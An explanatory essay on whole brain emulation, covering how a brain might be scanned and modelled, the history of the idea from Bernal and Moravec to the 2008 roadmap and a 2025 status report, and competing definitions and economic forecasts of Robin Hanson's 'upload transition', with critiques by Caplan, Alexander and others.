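# Whole brain emulation and the upload transition

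## What is whole brain emulation?

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for scanning a particular brain in fine detail and running a computer model that reproduces its internal causal workings as well as its outward behaviour. A running emulation of a human brain is called an upload, and making one is informally called "mind uploading". Nobody has made one. An upload would think and act much as the original person had, but because it would be software, a computer could copy it, store it or run it at a different speed.

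### From a brain to a running model

A human brain contains roughly a hundred billion nerve cells, or neurons. Each neuron collects signals from others along branching fibres, and when the combined input is strong enough it sends a brief electrical pulse, a spike, down a longer fibre, the axon. The axon ends at synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes its signal to the next, usually by releasing a chemical. Some synapses make the receiving neuron more likely to spike and others make it less likely, and they vary in strength. Those strengths change with use, and over hours and days some synapses appear while others vanish. Learning and memory depend on these changes, which are called plasticity.

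The usual proposal for copying a brain is to start with a dead one and preserve it, with chemicals or by freezing, to keep its fine structure intact. Technicians cut the brain into slices, often only tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), and image each slice with an electron microscope. Software aligns the images, follows every neuron from slice to slice and marks the synapses, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and the synapses that join them. Modellers then add details the map doesn't specify, such as the type of each cell and the strength of each synapse, and write equations for how each part responds to its inputs, which a computer runs.

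*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), the "roadmap" from which most later technical discussion starts, calls these stages scanning, translation and simulation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) adds an earlier stage, recording the activity of neurons in a living brain. Electron microscopy shows the wiring well but reveals little about the molecules that determine how strongly a synapse acts or how readily a cell spikes. Recordings help to set those values in the model, and they also provide data for testing the finished model.

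Merkle (1989), in *Large Scale Analysis of Neural Structures*, pointed to one reason to think that pictures of a dead brain could hold a person's memories. In sea snails, a known synapse looked different in trained animals than in untrained ones, and the difference correlated with the synapse's strength. This evidence covers only one synapse in a snail, and Zanichelli and colleagues still list inferring function from structure as an unsolved problem. Anything the brain holds only as ongoing activity would be lost in any case, and Sandberg and Bostrom expect an upload to have amnesia for the period just before the scan.

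The model also needs something to sense and act on. Sandberg and Bostrom describe a brain emulator that exchanges nerve signals with a simulated body, which moves in a simulated environment. A robot body in the real world could replace both. An emulation could run for a short time without much of this, but they note that people deprived of sensation or movement show mental deficits within a few days. Robin Hanson, an economist whose 1994 essay in Extropy was the first to examine what uploads would do to an economy, expected an upload with no connection to the world to go mad. He thought crude eyes and fingers would be enough at first, at least for work such as mathematics or writing novels.

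### Emulation and simulation

The word "emulation" comes from computing, where an emulator can, for example, let a modern machine run games written for an old console. It reproduces what the console's chips did to the data in memory, without modeling the console's electronics. Sandberg and Bostrom apply the term to brains. They distinguish emulation, which mimics the internal causal process that produces a system's outward results, from simulation, which mimics the results themselves.

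A footnote in the roadmap gives a stricter version. Take a system S with a state x. At each step a rule f combines the present state with the input I to give the next state, and a second rule g turns the state into an output O:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), I(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t))

A model T of S has its own state X, update rule F and output rule G. T simulates S if, when it starts in a matching state and receives the same inputs, it gives the same outputs as S within some tolerance. T emulates S if, in addition, F is the same rule as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

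For example, suppose S keeps a running total of the numbers it receives and reports only whether the total is odd or even. A machine that stores only "odd" or "even" will always give the correct report, but it only simulates S, because each of its two states corresponds to many different totals. A machine that stores the whole total emulates S, even if it uses binary where S uses decimal. Only the second machine stores enough information to determine whether the total has passed 100.

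Read strictly, the definition is too demanding for brains, because even a network of three neurons can be chaotic, which means that tiny initial differences grow until two copies behave quite differently. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, on which the model's errors need only be smaller than the noise already present in the brain. Such an emulation would say things the original person might have said, but would not predict what that person would actually have said.

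The definition also leaves open how detailed the match must be. A model that faithfully copies the signals between neurons but only approximates the chemistry within each one is an emulation at one level and a simulation at the level below. Zanichelli and colleagues say an emulation implements the same causal dynamics "at a chosen level of biophysical detail". Emulation at a chosen level can work only if there is some level below which only the combined effects of events matter, a condition known as scale separation.

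They illustrate the distinction with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model could learn the writer's style and opinions well enough to produce convincing new entries. But if asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it would most likely invent something plausible, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would either find the memory or report that there was none. A diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it, since many different brains could have produced the same pages.

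Recording more of a person's life would help less than one might hope. Sandberg and Bostrom consider whether a record of everything a person saw, heard and did might be enough to rebuild the brain. They estimate that a lifetime's record would contain under 2 × 10^14 bits. The brain has at least 10^14 synapses, among some 10^22 possible pairings of neurons. If the wiring followed no pattern, specifying which neurons are connected would take about 28 bits per synapse. The total would be some fourteen times the size of the whole recording, before counting the synapses' strengths. Real wiring does have patterns, so the true gap is smaller, but most of what the recording captures is about the world rather than the brain.

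Good imitation, then, is weak evidence of emulation, and Zanichelli and colleagues judge models partly by what is inside them. They use the term "minimal brain emulation" for the least a model must contain to count as an emulation. They treat its faithfulness as a separate question, to be settled by measurement. For a model to count as "whole brain", a phrase researchers use loosely, they require it to include at least 90% of the original brain's neurons.

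### Porting software that nobody understands

In an essay in Extropy, Hanson explains the appeal of this approach by comparing it to porting software. A programmer who wants to run an old program on a new kind of computer can rewrite it from scratch, which requires knowing what the program does and how. Or the programmer can port it, translating it piece by piece into a form the new machine can run. Porting requires knowing the program's language, but not why the program works.

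On this analogy, designing an artificial intelligence is the rewrite and uploading is the port. The "language" is the behaviour of small brain units: synapses, cells, or perhaps clusters of cells. If researchers had a good enough model of how each type of unit changes in response to its neighbours, and could tell from a scan which units a brain contains and how they connect, they could assemble a model that should behave like the original without needing a theory of intelligence.

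Sandberg and Bostrom make the same claim in the language of neuroscience. They argue that emulation needs a database of the brain's parts and the local rules by which those parts change. They treat the reasons for a piece of cortex's organisation as a separate question. Their example is coherent oscillations, rhythms in which many neurons spike together and which may help the brain bind features into a single perception. If these rhythms arise from the properties of neurons and their connections, a correct model of the neurons will produce them, even if the modellers didn't know they mattered.

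Comparing emulation to porting software makes it look easier than it is in one respect. A programmer who ports software has a manual for the language and an exact copy of the source code. Neuroscientists still have an incomplete understanding of how the brain's components work, and they must reconstruct its organization from images of damaged tissue. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that emulation requires some understanding of brain function, because researchers have to know which data to collect and how to tell whether the model is working. They claim that the amount needed falls far short of a full theory of the mind. That seems right, but it does not make the low-level knowledge easy to get.

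### Destructive, gradual and non-destructive uploading

The slicing procedure destroys the original brain. The philosopher Chalmers (2014) describes two alternatives in *Mind Uploading*. Gradual uploading replaces the brain piece by piece while the person stays alive, with each artificial part taking over the function of the part it replaces. Non-destructive uploading would record all the necessary information and leave the brain intact, so the person and the upload would both exist afterwards.

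The best-known description of the gradual route is also one of the oldest. Moravec (1978), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, imagined surgery on a conscious patient. The surgeon, probably a machine, examines a clump of about a hundred neurons and writes a program to simulate it. Fine wires connect the program to the surrounding brain. The patient holds a button that switches between the living clump and the program, and presses it until satisfied that there is no difference. The surgeon then removes the clump and moves on to the next, until the whole mind is running on a computer beside the operating table.

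Sandberg and Bostrom expect the destructive method to come first because it is technically the simplest. Dead, preserved tissue stays still, and a microscopist can stain it, cut it up, or expose it to doses of energy that would kill a patient. None of this is possible with a living brain, which also moves. In cats, each pulse of blood shifts the brain by 110 to 266 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre), while the thinnest axons are about 0.05 micrometres wide. Magnetic resonance imaging was the only non-invasive method that seemed feasible to them even in principle, but the random drift of water molecules limits its resolution to about 7.7 micrometres, roughly 150 times the width of such an axon.

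Sandberg and Bostrom's case against gradual replacement coming first is simpler and, if anything, stronger. The equipment would have to scan living tissue and also take over its function smoothly. Anyone with such equipment could already use it to scan a brain by taking it apart. Their argument about non-destructive scanning depends more on the instruments of the time, and they allow that microscopic medical robots might one day overcome those instruments' limits. Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still describe mapping a brain's wiring as inherently destructive and carried out after death.

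### How the idea developed

In an appendix on history, Sandberg and Bostrom trace the idea to the scientist J. D. Bernal, who in 1929 imagined people replacing their brain cells one by one with synthetic parts. The idea later appeared in fiction, including Arthur C. Clarke's novel *The City and the Stars* (1956), in which a central computer stores the minds of a city's inhabitants and repeatedly puts them into new bodies.

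Moravec, a roboticist, wrote the first version of the operating-theatre essay in 1976, and it already described many of the consequences that later writers explored. A mind on a computer could run a thousand times faster, make a thousand copies of itself, keep a backup on magnetic tape or travel to the moon by radio. The idea reached a wide audience through Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988). *After Life* (Moravec, 1989), an article adapted from the book, retells the operation with a robot hand that sinks through the brain layer by layer.

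The engineering literature begins at about the same time, with Ralph Merkle's report for the Xerox research centre in Palo Alto. Merkle reviewed what it would take to automate the tracing of neurons through electron-microscope images, which people then did by hand for a few hundred cells at most. He judged a complete analysis of the human brain's connections to be "only a few decades away". That was too hopeful, or at least early, since in September 2025 complete maps at the level of synapses existed only for small animals such as worms and fruit flies. Merkle also argued that, because nobody knew whether artificial intelligence would take ten years or five hundred, examining a working brain might be quicker than discovering the principles of intelligence afresh. This argument became common in later work.

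Hanson's 1994 essay started from the same uncertainty. He supposed that AI turns out to be very hard, and that computers become powerful enough to run a brain model before anyone can write a program with human-level ability. Moravec had focused on what uploading would be like for the person being uploaded, while Hanson asked how it would affect wages, loans and population. He later called uploads "ems".

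On 26 and 27 May 2007, the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford University, held a workshop on whether whole brain emulation was feasible. Merkle and Hanson took part, along with specialists in microscopy, neuroscience and nanotechnology. The 2008 roadmap grew out of a paper that had circulated among the participants. It describes itself as a first draft. To guard against idle speculation, it lists the assumptions on which emulation depends and the experiments that could show them to be false. It deliberately leaves out economics, ethics and personal identity.

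The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* reviews what had changed by September of that year. Zanichelli and colleagues cover the worm *C. elegans*, larval zebrafish, fruit flies, mice and humans. They too leave out ethics, consciousness and the survival of personality. They estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly toward brain emulation. A separate WBE Roadmap update group is preparing a revised, longer edition of the 2008 document, with drafts open to public comment.

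Both technical reports therefore deal with how to build an emulation. Most work on what would follow belongs to the line of research that Hanson began. The upload transition, a phrase from Hanson's 1994 essay, is the change from a world without running emulations of human brains to one in which they exist and matter.

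## What would count as the upload transition?

Hanson uses the phrase "upload transition" several times in the 1994 essay in Extropy but never defines it. The closest thing to a definition is the essay's account of the "dawn", the day uploads begin to matter.

### Hanson's dawn

Hanson supposes some people would agree to become uploads even if the scan destroyed their brains. If nobody had yet built human-level AI, human labour would still be valuable, so an upload could earn a wage, and investors could profit by paying for the scan and the hardware. The dawn is the day this money starts to flow, when Hanson expects people to begin creating uploads "in significant quantity".

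A laboratory could run a human emulation years before the dawn. Hanson expects the earliest attempts, "proto-uploads", to get important details wrong, such as how hormones regulate emotion, and most of them to go mad or attempt suicide. Even a flawless upload would not bring the dawn if it cost more than it could earn. But the dawn could come before uploads can do every job. They could start in trades that need little contact with the physical world, which is why Hanson thinks janitors' jobs would be safe for longer than programmers'.

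The money in question is spent on making uploads. Money for research on how to make them would probably come earlier. Sandberg and Bostrom guess that major economic actors would want solid demonstrations of the key technologies and a plausible path to profit before investing. A company could therefore spend billions on emulation research for a decade before the dawn.

Hanson gives no formula, but the condition for investing is easy to write down. Let S be the cost of scanning a person and building the model, c the cost of running one copy for an hour, w what a copy earns in an hour, and N the total number of hours that all the copies work. Ignoring interest, and the fall in w as copies crowd into a trade, the upload pays for itself if

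N × (w − c) > S

Copying spreads the cost of a scan across many uploads, so even a very expensive scan can be profitable. If the scan costs a billion dollars and each copy earns $20 an hour more than it costs to run, investors recover their money after 50 million hours of work. Five thousand copies working 2,000 hours a year would do that in five years. But if a copy costs more to run than it earns, every extra copy adds to the loss. The start of the transition therefore depends more on the running cost than on the price of a scan. Hanson similarly concludes that even if uploading a person were very expensive, uploads would still displace other workers, only more slowly.

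### How the upload era ends

Hanson calls the period after the dawn the upload era, and describes two developments that would end it. One is human-level AI that runs on hardware cheap enough to compete with uploads. The other is enough knowledge of the brain's large-scale organisation to redesign minds substantially, perhaps by merging two copies or by splitting off "partials", pieces of a mind that run separately. Uploads need not disappear in either case, but many of Hanson's predictions would no longer apply, because they depend on uploads having ordinary human minds and on no other software being able to do the same work as cheaply.

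The era could be short. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) extrapolates from the lengths of earlier economic eras and estimates that it would last a year or two by the calendar. For an upload running at a thousand times human speed, which Hanson takes to be typical, that would be one or two thousand years of experience. Anna Salamon also calls emulation "not a stable resting point" in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with the researcher Carl Shulman.

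The end of the era may be harder to date than its beginning. In the blog post *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, Hanson expects uploads to displace almost all human workers over a short period, but thinks they might then stay competitive with other software in many jobs for a long time. If so, people alive at the time might not agree that the era had ended.

### The roadmap's success levels

Where Hanson's threshold is economic, Sandberg and Bostrom grade emulations mainly by how much of the original they reproduce. They list nine success levels.

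| Level | Name | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Parts list | An inventory of all the brain's objects of a given size, with their properties and interactions |
| 1b | Complete scan | A three-dimensional, high-resolution scan of an entire brain |
| 2 | Brain database | The scan and the parts list combined, so that each object in the scan matches an object in the model |
| 3 | Functional brain emulation | A running model that shows a substantial range of the basic activity typical of the species, such as deep sleep or wakefulness |
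| 4 | Species generic brain emulation | The full range of behaviour and learning ability typical of the species |
| 5 | Individual brain emulation | Activity characteristic of one particular brain, and more like that brain's than any other's |
| 6a | Social role-fit emulation | The ability to fill a particular social role, such as a job, and to be accepted in it |
| 6b | Mind emulation | Subjective experience of the same kind that the scanned brain would have had |
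| 6c | Personal identity emulation | Survival: the emulation is a continuation of the original mind |

No simulation runs at levels 1a, 1b and 2. Sandberg and Bostrom regard these levels as useful milestones but not as emulations. The parts list (1a) can be at any scale, so a catalogue of cells and synapses would qualify, as would a much longer one of molecules. The scan (1b) adds the location of everything in one particular brain.

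The parts of a level 3 model interact in the right general way, but the model might do little more than fall asleep and wake up, and it need not be able to hold a conversation. Level 4 requires everything that people in general can do, including adapting and learning over long periods. At level 5 the emulation must also keep most of the memories and skills of the person who was scanned. For an animal, the corresponding test is whether someone who knew the animal would recognise the emulation.

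Level 6a is the first that depends on how other people respond. In the limiting case, the emulation would pass a personalised Turing test, in which people who knew the original could not tell its answers from that person's. Sandberg and Bostrom also call this level "person emulation". This is confusing because elsewhere they define a person emulation as one that has a particular person's mind, and an emulation could do a job without meeting that definition. They regard 6b and 6c, which concern consciousness and identity, as philosophical criteria.

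They concentrate on levels 1 to 5 because they find the level 6 criteria poorly understood and hard to turn into tests. They also say it isn't clear how far success at levels 4 and 5 would also achieve level 6. Their roadmap ends with a demonstration of "an interactive human emulation", but doesn't specify its price or the success level it must reach. Researchers could therefore complete the roadmap and still be far from the transition Hanson describes.

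### Where the line could go

The earliest plausible threshold is the first human emulation that works at all. Observers could check whether the model contains nearly all of the scanned brain's neurons (Zanichelli and colleagues ask for 90%) and whether its activity shows recognisable sleeping and waking states. People could still dispute the date, because "a substantial range" of basic activity is vague. Emulations could also pass this threshold well before any other, since Hanson's proto-uploads might pass it but be unable to work, learn normally or stay sane.

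The evidence for the first generic emulation with the full human range (level 4) would be scores inside the normal range on the kinds of tests psychologists already use for language, reasoning, memory and emotion. Learning takes longer to check. Zanichelli and colleagues grade models by whether they learn over seconds, days or years. An emulation running at human speed would need years to demonstrate the last of these, so people might recognise this threshold only in retrospect.

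A generic emulation might not reproduce any particular person. Suppose a scan recorded how the neurons connect but not the strengths of the synapses, and the modellers filled in typical values. The result might have an ordinary human ability to learn but no memory of the scanned person's life, so it would meet level 4 but not level 5. It could still bring about Hanson's dawn if one copy learned a trade and investors then copied the trained version, because the economic argument requires emulations that can work, whether or not they resemble the people scanned.

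Testing for the first individual emulation (level 5) means comparing it with the person who was scanned. For snails and insects, Sandberg and Bostrom suggest training the animal before the scan and checking whether its emulation still has the trained response. A human volunteer could leave the examiners a sealed record of private memories, and friends could ask their own questions. An emulation that had lost much of the person's past could still pass, as long as it resembled the original more than anyone else and kept most of what the original knew.

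Now suppose that such an emulation costs $5 million a day to run, or more than $200,000 an hour. Almost no employer would pay that, so wages would stay where they were, even though the emulation's existence would immediately raise every question about consciousness and survival. According to notes for an episode of the Future of Work Podcast (2016) about Hanson's book, even if the technology existed today, emulations would matter only once they cost no more than paying people to do the same jobs. A few very rich people might still buy uploads of themselves to escape death. That would bring money into uploads, but for a different reason from Hanson's, and only from people who could afford the bill.

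Whether an upload can hold a human job (level 6a) depends partly on the law and on the people around it, though the first one to do so looks easy to spot, since an employer either keeps it on or doesn't. The same software would fail level 6a in a country that bans uploads from working, even if it passed in a neighbouring country that allows it. Employment is also a poor measure of fidelity, because an emulation that had forgotten its childhood might still make a good contract lawyer, and a perfect emulation of someone who never learned a trade might find no work.

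The point at which uploads become cheaper than human workers matters more economically than the employment of a single upload, which could also be a publicity exercise. Hanson uses this threshold in the 2016 book, expecting ems to displace people in most jobs "when they can be made cheaply". Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, expects the labour market to change once emulations are "cheap enough to substitute for human labor", and notes that they could substitute for people whether or not we think they have mental states. An observer would compare the price of running an upload with the wage for the same output, and the result would differ between trades. An upload that costs $300 an hour undercuts a lawyer who charges $500, but not a cleaner who earns $20.

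This is close to Hanson's dawn, but the two could happen at different times. A fast upload might be profitable even if it cost more per hour than a person. At a thousand times human speed, it could do a year's legal work in about two hours, and a client in a hurry might pay a large premium for that. The dawn would then come before uploads were cheaper than people. Or uploads might be cheaper than people for years before the dawn, if a law against copying kept investors away.

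Some readers of *The Age of Em* describe its starting point differently. The economist Bryan Caplan, in a critical review for Econlib (2016), dates the era from when emulations become "practically feasible". Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* dates it from when uploading a mind becomes possible. Hanson, however, assumes cheap emulations from the outset. A technology can be possible for decades before it is cheap, and Hanson's economic predictions would not apply during those decades.

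The latest candidate is the point at which uploads make up a large share of the population or produce a large share of output. Statistical offices could measure output from wages and sales, much as they do now. Measuring population would be harder, because a thousand uploads running at a thousand times human speed do as much thinking in a day as a million people, and census takers would have to decide whether to count backups that aren't running. In the summary of the chapter *Variations* in *The Age of Em*, Hanson weights each upload by its speed when he measures the upload population.

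Uploads could also be numerous but produce very little. Hanson expects many uploads to retire to very slow speeds, at which they cost almost nothing to run. A society could house billions of these retirees and get almost no work from them. Uploads would then make up most of the population while biological humans still did nearly all the work, so output seems the better measure when the question is about the economy.

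### A date, a period or a boundary

The question is hard partly because "transition" can mean a date, a period of change, or the boundary between two kinds of world. Hanson uses it in more than one way. The dawn he describes is a date, but when he warns in Extropy that a delayed transition "might be more sudden", he must mean a period, because only something that takes time can be fast or slow. He also means a period in *The Age of Em*, where he calls the transition broad or narrow depending on which of the necessary technologies is ready last.

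Katja Grace treats it the same way in *Superintelligence 27*, her notes for a reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, where she questions whether an "emulation transition" would be slower than a transition to AI. Bostrom's book also uses the word in the boundary sense. He describes the agricultural and industrial revolutions as transitions between growth modes, each with its own typical rate of economic growth, and considers what another transition would bring. In the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, the interviewer also assumes a boundary with a different world beyond it when asking about "post-em-transition society". Hanson also uses the word for a change within the upload era. In *Variations*, the first ems run at about human speed, and an "early transition" takes most of them to around a thousand times that speed.

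These differences can make people who expect the same events seem to disagree about the future. Suppose the first human emulation runs in 2070, uploads become profitable workers in 2085, and by 2088 they do most of the world's paid work. One historian might say the transition happened in 2070, another that it took eighteen years, and a third that it took three and was sudden. They agree about what happened but disagree about which events mark the start and end of the transition, so a forecast of a "sudden" transition is unclear unless the forecaster specifies those events.

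From here on, "the upload transition" means the period that starts at Hanson's dawn, when people begin making uploads in quantity because the uploads' work covers the cost of making them, and ends when uploads do most of the paid work. It is the first part of the upload era, which also starts at the dawn. The first working human emulation is a separate and probably earlier event.

An economic definition has practical advantages. Most of the interesting predictions about wages, population and growth depend on uploads competing for work, and would not follow from one emulation in a laboratory. Outsiders can also check prices, contracts and employment figures without first settling whether an upload is conscious or whether the scanned person has survived.

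This definition also has a drawback. If uploads are conscious, what happens to them matters morally from the first one, including any proto-upload that suffers in a laboratory long before Hanson's dawn. A world that was home to a million uploads but banned them from working would also be very different from ours, yet by this definition it would not have gone through the transition. Neither would a world in which other software already did the work more cheaply when the first upload was ready. People there might still upload themselves to live longer, but nobody would pay to create uploads as workers.

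## Why is it treated as a distinct event?

Farming, steam power and computers changed what workers did, but the workers themselves stayed much the same. Each took many years to raise and train, thought at roughly one speed, could be in only one place at a time, and died without passing on most of what they knew. None of this has to be true of an upload. Hanson adds that the effects of uploads should be unusually easy to forecast, and Sandberg and Bostrom argue that progress toward them is unusually easy to measure.

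### What software makes possible for a mind

The contract lawyer in Hanson's Extropy essay is software, so she can be copied. A computer reads the state of her brain model and writes it into a second machine. Nobody has to raise or train the second lawyer. Both remember the same childhood and law school, and they begin to diverge once their experiences differ. Each copy needs its own hardware, so the number of copies depends on price. Most other questions about them are legal. Hanson assumes for simplicity that the original keeps the job, the spouse and the paintings, but a court could decide otherwise. It would also have to decide whom to punish when one copy commits a crime. Hanson suggests that the law could hold every copy responsible, and that families of copies could then insure themselves against fines. A legislature could also forbid copying altogether.

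In *Book Review* (2016), a long Slate Star Codex review of *The Age of Em*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander illustrates saving and restoring with a surgeon who performs five operations a day and needs to remember nothing from one day to the next. The hospital saves the surgeon's state after one good night's sleep, starts a copy from it each morning, and deletes the copy when it tires. The hospital always has a rested surgeon and never pays for another night's sleep. The method fails in any job that depends on remembering the day before, since a restored mind has lost everything since the save. Storage costs money, so Hanson describes backups as near-immortality only "for those who could afford it". Lawmakers or courts would have to decide whether deleting the tired surgeon is homicide.

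A model's speed depends on its hardware, so an upload can also run slowly to save money. Alexander imagines an upload with $10 in savings when a year at normal speed costs $100. At a thousandth of normal speed, a calendar year costs ten cents, which $10 earns at 1% interest. The upload can then retire indefinitely, experiencing about one week every nineteen years. Being software lets it run slowly, but the retirement also requires that costs fall in proportion to speed, that interest keeps up with prices, and that somebody keeps the computer on for centuries.

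An upload running much faster than a human would find an ordinary body unbearably sluggish, so Hanson proposes shrinking the body in proportion to the speedup. He calculates that an upload at about 260 times human speed could have a human-shaped body 7 millimetres tall, with a brain that fits inside its head and uses 16 watts. It would glow in air, or live underwater to keep cool. This calculation assumes molecular-scale mechanical computers, which nobody has made.

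An upload could also travel as data. Hanson assumes that a brain model needs about 10^15 bits of memory. A connection carrying ten billion bits a second would take 28 hours to send that much, and one a hundred times faster would take 17 minutes. The sender still has the original afterwards, so traveling this way means copying the upload and then deleting the original. Hanson worries that a pirate who obtained one copy could make millions more and torture them into working, and he thinks uploads might refuse to travel as bits without strong encryption.

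These abilities are not unique to uploads, since any AI program can be copied, saved, sped up or sent. In aleph.se's *Review of Robin Hanson’s The Age of Em*, Sandberg likewise argues that labour that can be copied would make the economy grow radically faster whether it came from uploads or from AI. But an upload is a copy of a person, with that person's memories and wants, and Hanson's argument about forecasting depends on this difference.

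### Why the effects might be predictable

Hanson opens the 1994 essay with a problem that affects most writing about the future. We may be confident that people will eventually settle space or build things atom by atom, but so much else will change first that we can hardly say what either would mean for an ordinary person. Uploads seemed to him an exception, "more like a crack of dawn than a fog", because we could foresee them more clearly than the period leading up to them.

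The argument's predictions depend on limits to what researchers understand about the brain. If they understand only its small parts, they can copy a mind but can't redesign it, so uploads will have human motives and abilities. For the same reason, other people won't change much in the meantime. They may surround themselves with computer aids, but their minds will be much the same, and without human-level AI most of them will still work for a living. So however many decades pass before uploads arrive, both the uploads and the people they compete with will be of a kind that economists and psychologists already study. In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, a Scientific American interview with the journalist John Horgan, Hanson says that uploads would keep even those human desires that no longer served a purpose.

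Most forecasts in *The Age of Em* combine a finding about people with a fact about software. For example, Hanson cites research that mental fatigue lowers performance by about 0.1% a minute and that rest restores it at about 1% a minute. Workers therefore need to rest for roughly a tenth of the working day, in breaks no more than an hour or two apart. An upload would also tire, but it could be copied, so Hanson expects employers to design many tasks to last about an hour and give them to short-lived copies.

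Hanson also expects uploads to crowd into cities. Baum (2017), in an academic review titled *The Social Science of Computerized Brains*, praises the book's use of social science but finds some of its extrapolations strained. For example, the book supports its claim about cities with a press article on the size of Amazon's data centres. Hanson replies in *Baum on Age of Em*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that economists understand the forces that draw activity together and those that push it apart. Uploads would greatly weaken the main force against crowding, which is traffic, and leave most of the other forces in place. Distance would still matter to uploads because light takes a tenth of a millisecond to cross 30 kilometres. At a thousand times human speed, that feels like a tenth of a second, enough to make a conversation awkward. I find no reply from Baum on this point that would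 weaken Hanson's argument, and the prediction looks reasonable despite the poor citation.

It is less clear whether social science as a whole applies to uploads. The physicist Richard Jones doubts it, and Hanson replies in Overcoming Bias' *Age of Em Criticism* that economists already apply their theories to past and distant societies with very different technology. But nobody in those societies could be copied or restored from a backup, so the comparison is weakest for the most unusual features of uploads.

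The record of long-range forecasting is also discouraging. Hanson cites several successes, but Alexander points out that most looked only 10 to 30 years ahead and predicted simple quantities. The exception is the 28 predictions that the engineer John Watkins made in 1900 about life a century later, and Alexander judges only eight of them at least somewhat correct. Watkins expected English to drop C, X and Q because they were inefficient, and Alexander thinks Hanson makes the same mistake whenever he assumes that competition will lead uploads to the best institutions. A critique in Washington Monthly likewise argues that competition finds new arrangements haltingly and in unexpected ways, so social scientists should identify the forces at work rather than make specific predictions.

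### The roadmap's case for studying emulation

In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom argue that emulation has a well-defined goal, which engineers could apparently reach by extending existing technology. Researchers can compare the resolution of today's scans, or the power of today's computers, with what a human brain would require. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that AI had no "clear metric of how far we are from success". The contrast was fair in 2008, but AI has since advanced much faster than emulation, so progress evidently didn't require a well-defined goal. The goal for emulation is also less fixed than it sounds, because the resolution and computing power required depend on how much detail a model needs, which nobody knows yet.

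Their other main reason is that they think copyable brains could have an immense economic impact, and that even an unlikely event of that magnitude deserves investigation. They respond to the complaint that such a study is premature by arguing that weak methods are better than none when so much may depend on the outcome. This is a good reason to study emulation, though it would apply equally to a change that took a century.

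To keep themselves honest, they adopt a standard from the computer scientist Nick Szabo, who had commented on drafts of Hanson's essay in the 1990s. *Falsifiable design* (2007), a post on Szabo's blog Unenumerated, starts from patent law. A patent must describe an invention well enough for another engineer in the field to build it, a requirement called enablement. No description of a technology decades away can meet this requirement. For example, no engineer could build a Dyson sphere, a structure enclosing a star to capture its energy, from the physicist Freeman Dyson's account.

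Szabo proposes a weaker requirement, that the description enable a research project whose experiments would lead to a working invention if they succeeded and would show that the design probably can't work if they failed. The designers must list the assumptions that no laboratory has tested, map the uncertainties, and propose experiments to reduce them. Szabo regards a design that nobody can test as entertaining science fiction. He makes an exception for fields such as computer science, where a mathematical proof may be enough, but asks for much more in chemistry and biology, where small unknowns can ruin a design. Emulation draws on both kinds of field, and most of its unknowns are biological.

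The standard can be applied to scale separation, the assumption that there is a level below which a model can summarise the details. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation is infeasible without it. Researchers could model a small animal's nervous system at the level of synapses and compare the model's behaviour with the animal's. If the model failed because it left out the chemistry inside the cells, that level would be ruled out. Proponents could then move to a finer level, so one failure would make emulation harder without refuting it. Only a long run of such failures, or a demonstration that the required level is beyond any practical computer, could falsify the idea.

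Szabo's standard also does not help with the social questions, because nobody can run a small trial of an economy of uploads the way a laboratory can test a model of a worm.

### Is it only more automation?

One could see uploads as a further step in a process already under way. Alexander imagines a battery company that replaces its workers with robots, its inventor with a design algorithm and its chief executive with business software, each time because it is profitable. He treats Hanson's world as an intermediate stage of the same process. Brain implants suggest a similar continuity, since a person might acquire artificial parts one at a time with no obvious moment of change.

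Hanson argues in Extropy that uploading is distinct because artificial additions to a brain would do far less without the brain itself. An implant may make a lawyer faster, but there is still only one lawyer, who took decades to raise and train. Even if surgeons replaced the whole brain a clump at a time, as in Moravec's imagined operation, a computer could copy the complete person only once the last of the living tissue was gone. That change would matter to investors, though the patient might not notice it that day.

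In *If and Then*, a philosopher's attack on speculative ethics, Nordmann (2007) also denies that radical enhancement is simply the next step after familiar aids. Glasses help a body whose limits remain, and the help ends when the wearer takes them off. Nordmann criticizes proposals to remove the limits themselves.

Even if uploading becomes possible suddenly, the way people live may change gradually. Hanson expects early uploads to have poor bodies and to learn their jobs from human colleagues who work at ordinary speed, so running them much faster might not be worth the cost at first. The gradualist objection therefore weakens the claim that the transition would be sudden more than the claim that it would be different in kind.

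### Would uploads stay human enough to predict?

A more damaging objection is that the break would occur, but no one can predict what would follow it. In *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Caplan points out that Hanson reasons from how people typically behave while also saying that only a tiny, hand-picked group would be copied. Caplan expects employers to pick the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with little personal life who never complain. Uploads would then behave much like obedient AI, and most of Hanson's details would be roughly the opposite of the truth. In a later Econlib post, he put the share of wrong details at 90% or more.

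Hanson responded by challenging Caplan to check five random pages. Caplan picked 23 claims and lowered the estimate to 80%. In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson sets aside four of the verdicts as misreadings or beside the point, leaving 12 disagreements out of 19, or 63%. He attributes six of the 12 to Caplan's belief that uploads would be robot-like, and without those the figure drops to just under a third. Two more depend on Caplan's assumption that uploads would be slaves who own nothing. The sample is tiny and the two economists scored it themselves, but it shows that they disagree mostly about who gets copied and on what terms.

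Hanson says the most productive people he knows are nothing like robots, and that he found no research suggesting robot-like workers do best in modern jobs. In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan on Age of Em*, he adds that people have varied a good deal in the past without becoming incomprehensible. For example, between about 1820 and 1850, men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week on average, and historians still understand them by analogy with people today.

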